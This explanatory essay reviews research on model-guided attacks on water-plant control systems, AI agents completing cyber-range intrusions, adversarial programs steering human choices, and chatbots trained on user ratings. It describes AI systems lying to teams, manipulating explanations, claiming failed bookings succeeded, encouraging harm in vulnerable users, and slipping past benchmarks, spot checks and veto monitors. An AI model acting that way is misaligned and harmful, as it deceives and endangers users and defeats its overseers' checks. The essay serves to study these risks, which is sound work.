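Here d is the distance between a sensor's reading and its nearest safety limit, and r is the width of its safe range. The sum becomes very large as any reading approaches a limit. Broad scores like this were of little use because the search kept settling on the sensors that were easiest to upset, so the researchers set one goal at a time.

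The treatment plant's actuators allow 2²⁶ combinations of settings, or about 67 million, which is too many to try in a ten-second search. The researchers compared two ways of searching them. One generated combinations at random and kept the best. The other was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring combinations, combines parts of them, flips a few settings at random and repeats.

The surrogates' predictions came within 5% of the real reading 94% to 97% of the time. Most of the predictions were for only one second ahead, and a water tank hardly changes in a second, so the results on the real equipment are better evidence.

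Smart fuzzing reached 27 unsafe states, 13 in the treatment plant and 14 in the distribution network. An unsafe state means a reading outside the manufacturer's safe range or, in six cases, one consumer losing its water while the others kept theirs. These are warning signs of accidents such as floods or burst pipes, not accidents themselves. Flow and pressure readings typically became unsafe within 5 to 21 seconds. Tanks took about 5 to 15 minutes, and several never crossed their limits in the 20 minutes allowed. Chen and colleagues suspect that the surrogate, trained on a week or two of normal operation, had learned too little about how those tanks behave near their limits.

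Without any model, random settings reached nine of the 27 states. This comparison is somewhat unfair to random testing, because the researchers tried only ten random settings, while the guided search had ten runs for each goal. Guidance helped most clearly when the goal was to cut off a single consumer. The genetic algorithm succeeded for all six consumers, typically in about 15 seconds, while picking the best of many random candidates worked for none. The two searches did about equally well on most other goals, so a reasonable model seems to have been enough unless very few settings would work.

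Smart fuzzing reached six unsafe states that were missing from an existing expert benchmark of attacks on the treatment plant. The benchmark also includes attacks that smart fuzzing didn't look for, such as false sensor readings with no physical effect, so neither replaces the other.

The researchers then switched on the plant's attack detector, which checks whether actuators and sensors agree (if a valve is open, water should be flowing through the pipe) and whether the plant follows physical laws that should hold in normal operation. The detector caught every attack with all the checks on, but missed two when it used only the physical laws. To go undetected with those two attacks, an attacker would have to defeat the other checks as well, for instance by faking the readings they rely on.

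### Finding different causes of the same failure

A smart fuzzer stops at the first route it finds to each unsafe state, usually the simplest one. But a tank can overflow because too much water enters or because too little leaves, and a detector that catches one may miss the other. The fuzzer also tends to change settings that don't affect the result, which makes its attacks easier to detect.

Poskitt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Causally Different Tests for an Industrial Control System*, dealt with both problems on the same treatment plant. When their fuzzer found a successful test, it replayed the test with one manipulation removed. If the plant still reached the unsafe state, that manipulation wasn't a cause, and the fuzzer dropped it. It repeated this until every remaining manipulation was necessary. It then excluded all tests containing that set of causes and searched for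 another way to reach the same state.

A test with 20 manipulations has 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million, so checking them all would take far too long. If manipulations are instead removed one at a time, the number of replays is roughly proportional to the length of the test. This shortcut can leave in an unnecessary manipulation, but the researchers found none when they inspected the results by hand.

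Without the causal step, one minute of searching per goal produced between about 7,700 and 60,000 supposedly different tests, according to the plant's simulator. Nearly all were minor variations on a few causes. The causal fuzzer reduced them to 33 tests for 16 goals, 106% more than the 2019 fuzzer, which found one test per goal. The 17 extra tests were unevenly spread. One tank had six distinct routes to an overflow, while seven goals still had only one route each.

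Finding the causes took up to an hour per test on the real plant. For tank levels, which change slowly, the researchers ran most replays on the simulator in about ten minutes and used the plant only to confirm the final version. Poskitt and colleagues say a replay can fail just because the tanks started at a different level, so the method may misjudge some causes.

### AI agents in simulated networks

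Both water studies used purpose-built software that needed logs, goals and control of the network. Since then, general-purpose language models have become able to plan and carry out long intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attack computers without harming anyone.

AISI's first two ranges each contain a chain of planted weaknesses, and the agent starts with access to the network. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and involves a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes the other range, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

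Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found the FreeBSD flaw, was the first to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the office-IT part of the range, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model was the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

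OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones twice in its first ten attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later gave the model's score on The Last Ones as 3 of 10.

In December AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy. Despite its name, it imitates the office network of a commercial research company and has no industrial equipment. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it has no planted route to compromise, so the agent has to find one. The table shows complete solutions; a dash means these reports give no result.

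| Model | The Last Ones (office) | Cooling Tower (industrial) | Zero Energy (hardened office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10; 22 of 32 steps on average | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | None | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
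| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Three successes in ten attempts at Cooling Tower are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so they show that this model can carry out the attack but not how reliably. On Zero Energy, the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run doesn't count because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short.

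The Astra models did fairly sophisticated closed-loop probing on Zero Energy. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. Models had not shown this behaviour on earlier AISI ranges. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while a typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

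The agents had several advantages that a real attacker would lack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach internal systems without having to break in first. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching. One of Windows' main defences for stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The older ranges were easier still, because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

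The security company Frenos ran a different kind of test, which covered water and power sites directly. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that three leading commercial models wrote workable attack plans between 89.5% and 92.9% of the time, while the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) did so 36.2% of the time. These results are weak grounds for alarm, because the models worked from information Frenos supplied and sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have. Writing a plan also isn't probing, because no real plant responds to show where the plan is wrong.

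### From the testbed to a live plant

The intruder in the 2019 study starts roughly where a successful attack on an office network ends. Most plants try to keep their office and industrial networks apart, though, and crossing between them can be hard. Yeni Şafak reports that in January attackers used Claude to identify monitoring interfaces at a Mexican water utility but failed to breach its operational controls.

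An attacker who does get across has far fewer trials than someone testing software. Chen and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for one run, in which time a program that accepts a thousand inputs a second would process 1.2 million. After each run, they had to operate the testbed normally until its readings were safe again. One tank took so long to recover that they repeated the experiment with only one of their four combinations of model and search. An attacker can't arrange for a waterworks to refill a tank between trials, and the operators may well investigate after the first strange reading.

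Probing can also disrupt equipment by accident. Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, describes a routine scan for connected devices that made a nine-foot robotic arm swing round, and another that froze a chip-making system and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. This gives authorised testers a good reason to avoid the live plant. The risk deters saboteurs much less, though an accidental stoppage may expose them before their planned attack.

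Many hazardous plants also have safety systems with their own sensors and controllers, which shut the process down if a reading passes a set limit. Some protection is purely mechanical, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure, and no network command can override it. An attacker who pushes a reading to an unsafe level must therefore still get past these protections to cause damage. In 2017, however, human attackers broke into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware later named Triton. They were discovered after the controllers shut the plant down.

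Finally, a surrogate trained on one treatment plant can't predict another, because each plant has its own pipes, tanks and settings. Even the two Singapore testbeds needed separate models. Chen and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to full-sized plants. They couldn't check this because cities keep the details confidential.

An attacker can practise somewhere other than the target. According to press reports, the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, rehearsed on centrifuges of the same type. Researchers do this too. NLR's *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* describes a US facility that combines grid-scale hardware with simulation, so that engineers can test defences without affecting live systems. The 2023 water study used a simulator for most of its slow experiments.

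This reply is strongest for the parts that plants have in common. Two waterworks may use the same model of controller, and anyone who buys one can test its software on a bench as often as they like. If an AI agent finds a zero-day in that software, it will probably work at both sites. The physical process is harder to copy. An intruder could in principle train a surrogate by recording a plant's network traffic without sending any stimuli, but they would have to stay undetected for days. The recordings would also mostly show normal operation, which may not have been enough to model several of the tanks in the 2019 study.

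A plant's owner can practise this kind of probing more easily than an intruder can. The plant's engineers have its logs and drawings, and sometimes a simulator, and they can run the few tests that need real equipment during a planned shutdown.

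## Can a machine learn from people's responses how to steer their choices?

In the water-plant studies, researchers trained a surrogate model on a plant's logs and then searched it for harmful settings. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did much the same with people. They trained a neural network to imitate how people choose in simple computer games, then trained a second program, which they call the adversary, to steer that imitation. Finally, they had the adversary play against real people. In one version, though, the adversary's goal was a fair result.

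### Training the adversary on an imitation

Training the adversary took more clicks than people could reasonably provide, so the surrogate supplied them instead. For the first game, the researchers tried training runs of up to 900,000 steps. If each step had used one click from a real person, and each person had clicked 100 times, the longest run would have needed 9,000 people.

The surrogate is a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a short list of numbers that sums up what a player has done and won so far. On each trial, the network updates this memory with the player's last choice, the reward it brought and whatever is now on the screen, then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used such networks to imitate people with and without depression as they chose between two options.

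Training compares these probabilities with what people really did, and adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(Θ) = − Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

Here Θ is the network's adjustable settings, aₜⁿ is the choice that person n made on trial t, and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability the network gave to that choice. If someone chose left and the network had given left a probability of 0.8, the trial adds 0.22 to the total. If the network had given left only 0.1, the trial adds 2.30. Confident wrong predictions add the most, so training the network to reduce the total moves its probabilities towards people's real habits.

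The researchers then froze the surrogate and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. On each trial the adversary decides what the simulated player will see or win, and it earns a reward of its own, Rₜ, for the behaviour that the researchers want. Training looks for the strategy that makes the expected total as large as possible:

maximise E[Σₜ Rₜ]

E means the average over many simulated games, and the sum runs over all the trials in a game. Because only the total counts, the adversary can learn to give something up early to gain more later. It also has to keep to a budget, since otherwise it could reward players for one option and never for the other.

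### Two squares with equal rewards

In the first game, players chose between a left and a right square 100 times. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. The researchers picked one square as the target, and the adversary earned a reward whenever the player chose it.

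The game and its reward limit come from *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, a 2019 paper in which Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition to bias people's choices. The surrogate was trained on data they published on 484 players. The adversary was then tested on 157 new people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. On average, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that might be expected from equal rewards.

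The adversary assigned the same number of rewards to each square, but players never found out whether the square they didn't choose would have given a reward. Suppose someone clicks the target 70 times and finds 21 of its 25 rewards, and clicks the other square 30 times and finds only 3. To that player, the target seems to give a reward 30% of the time and the other square 10%, so it is sensible to prefer the target, even though the evidence is misleading.

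Dezfouli and colleagues worked out the adversary's tactics by watching it play against the surrogate. In one game, it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated player had come to prefer the target, occasional rewards were enough to maintain that preference, so the adversary saved the rest. It used up the other square's rewards while the player was choosing the target and would miss them. If the player switched squares, the adversary briefly made target rewards more frequent. Another simulated player tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits.

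Different kinds of learners need different tactics. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option. This adversary steered 73.4% of the algorithm's choices to the target, but only 58.1% when used against the surrogate of human players. The adversary trained for humans steered 55.2% of simulated Q-learners' choices. An attacker with a poor model of the target would lose most of the effect.

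### Arranging a test so that people slip

The second game tests attention. Players are supposed to press the space bar when they see a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they see a rare one, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 trials, 90% show the common symbol, so players have 35 chances to press by mistake. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols.

The surrogate learned from 770 people who saw the symbols in random order. They made 9.5 errors on average, while the 139 people who got the adversary's order made 11.7. That is 23% more, or about two extra errors in 350 trials.

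The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, where people in the training data had been more likely to get them wrong. It still spread them out, because a cluster at the very end would have required players to stay alert only briefly.

The researchers analysed only people who made fewer than 32 errors, a cutoff they had set from the first group's performance, so the result leaves out the least careful players. Errors are also the outcome the experiment measures. If the adversary's order pushed someone from 30 errors to 33, that person was excluded, so the true effect may be somewhat larger than the reported one. However, the two groups took the test at different times, and some of the gap could come from differences between the people in them.

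### Building trust and spending it

The third game has ten rounds. In each round, the human player (the investor) receives 20 units worth one cent each and can send any number of them to the adversary, which acts as the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends. The adversary then returns 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount.

Suppose that the investor sends 10 units and keeps 10. The adversary receives 30, and the round can end in five ways:

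| Share returned | Investor's total for the round | Adversary's total for the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 30 |
| 25% | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 15 |
| 75% | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |

An adversary that sought profit would return nothing if this were the only round. With more rounds to come, it can gain by being generous, because the surrogate had learned from 232 people who received random repayments and usually invested more after a generous round. Suppose a cautious investor sends only 4 units, which become 12, and the adversary returns 75%, or 9 units. If the investor sends 14 units next time instead of 4, the adversary receives 42 instead of 12 and can easily recover the 9 units it gave back.

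The profit-seeking adversary learned to steer people's choices. It repaid a lot early on, especially to people who invested little, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a strategy of random repayments did.

Another adversary was designed to make the two players' final totals as equal as possible. When the investor sends 10 units, an equal split needs a repayment of one third, which isn't among the five options, so this adversary returned around 30% on average. It couldn't equalise a round in which the investor sent fewer than 5 units. An investor who sends 4, for example, keeps 16, while the adversary has only 12 even if it returns nothing. So it too began with generous repayments to raise investments, and later repaid in proportion to what it received. Against 155 people, it left a significantly smaller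 gap in earnings than either random repayments or the profit-seeking adversary.

The two adversaries had opposite goals but played similarly at first, so an investor who judged the trustee by its first few repayments would have had little chance of telling them apart.

### What the adversary learned from its players

All of the adversary's training took place before it was used with participants, against surrogates that had learned from other people. In an article for CSIRO, the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, Donnellan (2021) wrote that in each experiment "the machine learned from participants' responses". Readers could easily take this to mean that the adversary improved by training on the participants themselves, a common misreading of the study.

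In the choice and trust games, the adversary used closed-loop probing. It picked each move using the surrogate's record of the person's earlier choices, but its strategy stayed the same for every player. In the attention test, it used open-loop probing. It received the trial number and a count of the symbols shown so far, but no information about the person. People's reactions do, however, change chatbots that are trained on users' approval.

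Donnellan also describes the AI as successful about 70% of the time in the first game. That figure is the share of clicks that went to the target, and about half of all clicks would have gone there without an adversary.

This division of labour partly avoids the sample-size problem. The surrogate learns how players generally react from hundreds of people's data, so the adversary needs only one person's recent choices to decide when to place a reward.

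### A simple rule worked equally well

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2020 study. The closest to one is the competition that Dan and Loewenstein announced, which used the same task of 100 choices and 25 rewards per option. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

The winning entry was a rule that Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem wrote by hand and describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). They guessed that people like regular patterns, even when the patterns bring no extra money. Their rule first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and later shortened the gaps again. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped and resumed only when the player went back to the target for a while.

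People chose the target 70.4% and 69.2% of the time under two nearly identical versions of the rule, an average of 69.8% across 262 people. The learned adversary achieved 70%. Three researchers with a plausible idea about psychology could therefore match the neural networks on this task. The two methods were never tested on the same group of people, though, so they may not be equally good. The learned method has two advantages: it needs no such idea, and it also worked on two quite different games.

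It isn't clear that the pattern itself steered players' choices. The hand-written rule also hid rewards on the other option when the player was committed to the target, much as the learned adversary did. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the appeal of regularity from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. They argue that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies only the pattern.

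The competition's organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), reached a rather different conclusion in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*. They asked whether mathematical models of choice can shape behaviour better than psychological principles, and concluded that the mathematical approach was the most successful. The conclusions probably differ because the two papers compare different entries. An earlier preprint by the organisers covered only schedules fixed in advance, whereas the hand-written rule reacted to each player's choices.

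In the competition, the hand-written rule had a large effect on where people clicked but cost the people it swayed only about three cents each. Players under the rule won about 25 cents each, no more than they would have won by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 cents on average, and the rest won 24.6.

### When the surrogate is wrong

The adversaries in the choice and trust games did somewhat better in simulation than against people. In the choice game, the surrogate picked the target 76.4% of the time, while people picked it 70%. Measured from the 50% baseline, the effect on people was about three quarters of the simulated effect.

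One reason could be that the people in the test differed from those who supplied the training data. Another possible reason, which applies to surrogates in general, is extrapolation error. The surrogate learned from people playing without an adversary, but a good adversary creates situations that rarely or never came up in those games. The surrogate's predictions in those situations are guesses, so the adversary may learn tricks that work only on the surrogate. Extrapolation error may also explain the water-plant surrogates' trouble with some tanks.

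Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan kept their networks small to reduce the risk of learning quirks of the training data. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* reports that the network's memory held ten numbers in the choice game, eight in the attention test and three in the trust game. However, a small network may also miss real features of human behaviour.

They also suggest testing the adversary on people, adding those responses to the training data, retraining the surrogate and repeating the process. They expect this process to settle on the desired behaviour in many cases, but they didn't try it. It would also lose part of the surrogate's advantage, because each round needs new volunteers.

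In vision, the gap between model and person can be much wider, and a manipulation that works on a model may have a real but tiny effect on people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports tests with pictures that researchers had altered very slightly to fool neural networks. In one experiment, people choosing between two answers gave the one the alteration favoured on 52% of trials. A neural network that the alteration had not been tailored to did so 85.3% of the time.

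### How far the games resemble life

Players in the choice game can judge the two squares only by their position and payouts, and the adversary controls every payout. A person choosing between two shops can look at prices, remember earlier purchases and ask a friend. An online service used to steer that choice controls only some of this information.

The stakes were also tiny. Participants got 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiley face or unit in the two games with bonuses. Even in the trust game, investors got only $2 to play with over the ten rounds, so they had little reason to work out whether the game was fair. People might be much more careful with their savings, though we can't tell from these experiments how much more.

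The choice game was in one way harder for the adversary than a real market would be. A real company can offer a discount, and doesn't have to reward its competitors' customers as often as its own. The 25-reward limit ruled this out, so the game measured how well the adversary could steer people's choices through timing alone. The experiment ended with the hundredth choice, so it didn't show whether the preference lasted.

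### Misleading a team

Later experiments made the adversary an AI assistant. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three university students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI teammate. In each round the students answered alone, then saw everyone's answers, including the AI's, and discussed them. Each student divided influence points among the four team members according to how much they trusted each member's answers. The team scored the points it had given to members with the right answer.

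For example, suppose a student gives the AI 40 points and each of the three humans 20. If the AI and one human are right, the student contributes 60 points. If only that human is right, the contribution falls to 20. A wrong answer from a trusted AI therefore loses many points. But the students learn the correct answer at the end of the round and may trust the AI less in the next one, so an attacker has to choose in which rounds to lie.

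The AI gave the right answer 75% of the time in the first 10 rounds, then attacked in the last 15. During the attack, it predicted how the students would divide their points on each question, then chose whether to tell the truth. When it lied, it backed the answer of the team's most accurate member so far, if that person was wrong on the current question. A trusted human already believed the false answer, so the AI never needed to invent an argument for it.

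The researchers compared two ways of predicting trust: a formula from psychology that counts each member's successes and failures, and a small neural network that learned from earlier teams and looked at the last five rounds. The 13 teams that faced the neural-network attacker scored significantly lower under attack than before it (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time). The 12 teams that faced the formula-based attacker also scored lower, but that drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The neural-network attacker did significantly more damage than the formula-based one (p < 0.05). Musaffar and colleagues show the size of the drops in a chart but don't give the numbers in the text.

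These results are weaker evidence of clever deception than they may seem. When the attack began, the students lost an adviser that had been right three times out of four, which alone would tend to lower their scores. No team faced an AI that gave wrong answers at random, so the experiment can't show how much the timing of the lies added. The difference between the two attackers suggests that a better model of trust helps, but each attacker faced only 12 or 13 teams, so the finding needs repeating.

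The students did become suspicious. Under the neural-network attacker, they gave the AI's answers fewer and fewer points, but by then the attacker had already done much of the damage. They didn't learn to give more weight to their best human teammate.

Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in practice, because it depends on knowing immediately who was right. A medical team may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and sometimes never finds out. Without prompt feedback, an attacker would find it harder to predict the team's trust, but the team would also lack the information that made the students suspicious.

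### Changing the explanation and leaving the advice alone

An AI assistant can also influence people without giving false answers. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin changed only the reasons an AI gave for its advice. The four tasks were to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic.

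In each task, the AI recommended an answer and scored how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, supported it. A surrogate model, built with data from 42 to 80 people per task, predicted the final human decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. It was right 65% to 79% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because, if people nearly always follow the AI, a model that always predicts agreement will also be right most of the time.

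The researchers then adjusted the scores step by step until the surrogate predicted the decision they wanted. The new scores still had to add up in favour of the AI's original recommendation, so that the explanation wouldn't openly contradict it. In the income task, the researchers wanted people to judge that men earned over $50,000 and women didn't. The target in the reoffending task was for people to judge that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't.

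Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing error rates between groups. Suppose participants wrongly place 30% of low-earning men above $50,000, but only 10% of low-earning women. That 20-point gap counts as unfair treatment even if overall accuracy is good. Li and Yin also compared how often participants wrongly placed high earners in each group below $50,000.

Between 65 and 92 people per task saw the manipulated explanations, and others saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. The manipulation significantly widened the first kind of gap in the income and reoffending tasks (p < 0.05) and the second kind in the bias task (p < 0.01). The result for toxicity was only marginal (p < 0.1). As in the team experiment, the effect sizes appear in charts, and the significance levels don't measure how many decisions changed.

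This was open-loop probing, since the scores depended on the case and the surrogate, not on the individual participant. It needed only the advising AI's recommendations and enough records of how people had reacted to them, without access to the AI's inner workings. A company that runs a decision tool may well have such records already. Conversation gives an AI many more ways to influence a decision. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) found significant effects of manipulative chat assistants in a randomised trial with 233 people.

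Participants in the explanation study who saw manipulated explanations mostly rated them as no less useful or transparent than other participants rated the ordinary ones. The exception was the toxicity task, where they trusted the AI less than participants who saw LIME explanations did. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. But each participant saw only one kind of explanation, and someone who could compare two explanations of the same recommendation might be better at noticing problems.

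Li and Yin also used the technique to help people. They combined earlier human judgements with the AI's recommendations to estimate the right answer in each case, then tuned the explanations to lead people towards it. This made people's decisions significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks. It made no significant difference in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time.

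## Do systems trained on people's reactions learn to exploit them?

In the choice experiments, researchers chose which behaviour the adversary should bring about. A company can build a similar system without intending to steer anyone, by keeping whatever its users react to best.

When an online shop runs an A/B test to compare two versions of a page, a person chooses what to test and can reject the winner. A recommender system, which picks posts or videos for each user, tests and learns from people's reactions with much less supervision. It predicts what someone will click on, shows it, and retrains on what happened. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) explains that platforms often randomise part of the feed to keep learning people's tastes.

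With a chatbot, the stimulus is a whole reply that the system writes itself. The company collects ratings of the replies, often trains a second model to predict them, and uses the ratings or predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Nobody has to design an experiment, because the replies already vary at random. The learning happens between one version of the model and the next.

High ratings show that a system pleases people, but people may rate a flattering falsehood as highly as a useful answer. To show that a system exploits people, researchers also need evidence that it won their approval by deceiving them or acting against their interests.

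### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the loop on simulated users to see what it would produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and repeated these steps:

1. The chatbot talks to a fresh batch of simulated users, 160 per environment in most runs.
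2. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are ignored.
4. One round of training makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the first group and less likely to write replies like the second.
5. The updated chatbot goes back to step 1, until the ratings stop rising.

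The simulated users resemble the surrogate players in the choice experiments but are cruder, because the researchers prompted an ordinary language model to play each user and didn't fit it to records of how real people rate chatbots.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, spread over four settings:

| Setting | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
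|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge towards something harmful, such as gambling, drug use or theft | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket, room or table, which the booking tool fails to make | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Action advice | Doubt about whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Omit the dangers, so that the user is more likely to do it |
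| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each setting, the honest reply led to lower ratings. The person booking a ticket couldn't see the tool's error message and tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot mentioned it. In the action-advice setting, a user who took the risk had a good time at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

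The original model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of its action advice and a tendency to agree with people about politics. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

### Finding the vulnerable 2%

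Every user in those first experiments gave gameable feedback, which is especially unrealistic for therapy because many people who ask for help with a gambling problem would be angry with a chatbot that told them to keep gambling. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most rewarded appropriate advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement to continue. The chatbot could read background notes suggesting that the users in this minority were gullible or overdependent on it.

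Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave the others appropriate advice. Suppose, for illustration, that vulnerable users rate good advice 4 and harmful encouragement 9, while the others rate them 8 and 2. Giving everyone good advice gets an average rating of 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.92, while encouraging everyone gets only 2.14. Encouraging the vulnerable users and advising the rest gets 8.02. The gain over giving everyone good advice is small, but training to maximise ratings still favours it.

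The word "gullible" might be too obvious a clue, so Williams and colleagues tried others, this time with vulnerable users making up half the population. In one version, the notes differed only in saying that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster than before, possibly because a warning that someone is gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful.

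In another version, both groups began with identical messages and no notes, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later responses. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. This is the closest the study comes to closed-loop probing of an individual, and the chatbot made many mistakes.

### Why a spot check can miss it

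Suppose that a reviewer picks 50 users at random and reads their conversations. Each has a 98% chance of not belonging to the vulnerable 2%, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

More than a third of such reviews would include nobody whom the chatbot treats badly. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such user, the reviewer needs to sample 149 users, or about 3,000 if the vulnerable group were 0.1% of users. The reviewer must also recognise the problem. If a harmful conversation looks harmless half the time, the reviewer needs 299 users instead of 149 for a 95% chance of spotting at least one case.

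Oversampling vulnerable people would help only if the reviewer knew how to find them. The experiment with favourite colours shows that a model can use a clue no reviewer would think of.

Standard tests often missed the bad behaviour too. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable feedback, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model. Benchmark questions are all worded in the same neutral way, so they seldom contain the clues that trigger the behaviour.

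### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy talk. But they improved the models' benchmark scores, so a developer relying on the benchmarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

Next, the researchers had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried vetoes based on a simple question about harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm score, as well as a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Vetoing often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and vetoing could fail in two ways.

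In therapy talk and political questions, the veto model removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. In booking assistance and action advice, the veto model missed too much. It stopped the chatbot from lying that a booking had gone through, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on their travel plans with discouraging remarks about the weather. Users might never suspect such remarks, though they would soon discover a missing ticket. The veto model missed this behaviour even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding such errors from the user as an example of deception.

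The chatbot's written reasoning didn't settle much either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it planned to deceive the user for that supposed benefit. But the instructions pressed the model very hard to explain its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the apparent manipulation may not have been deliberate.

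### What simulated users can't show

The experiment shows what training does when some people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would reward them, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users gameable. They also made the booking tool fail every time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not measure how often it does.

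For real people, a conversation can have consequences after it ends. A gambler may lose his savings and delete the app, or his wife may read the messages. Simulated users gave their ratings within one or two turns, so the chatbot never faced the delayed consequences that might have taught it to stop. Delay can also make things worse, because a user may give a thumbs-up weeks before he finds himself in debt.

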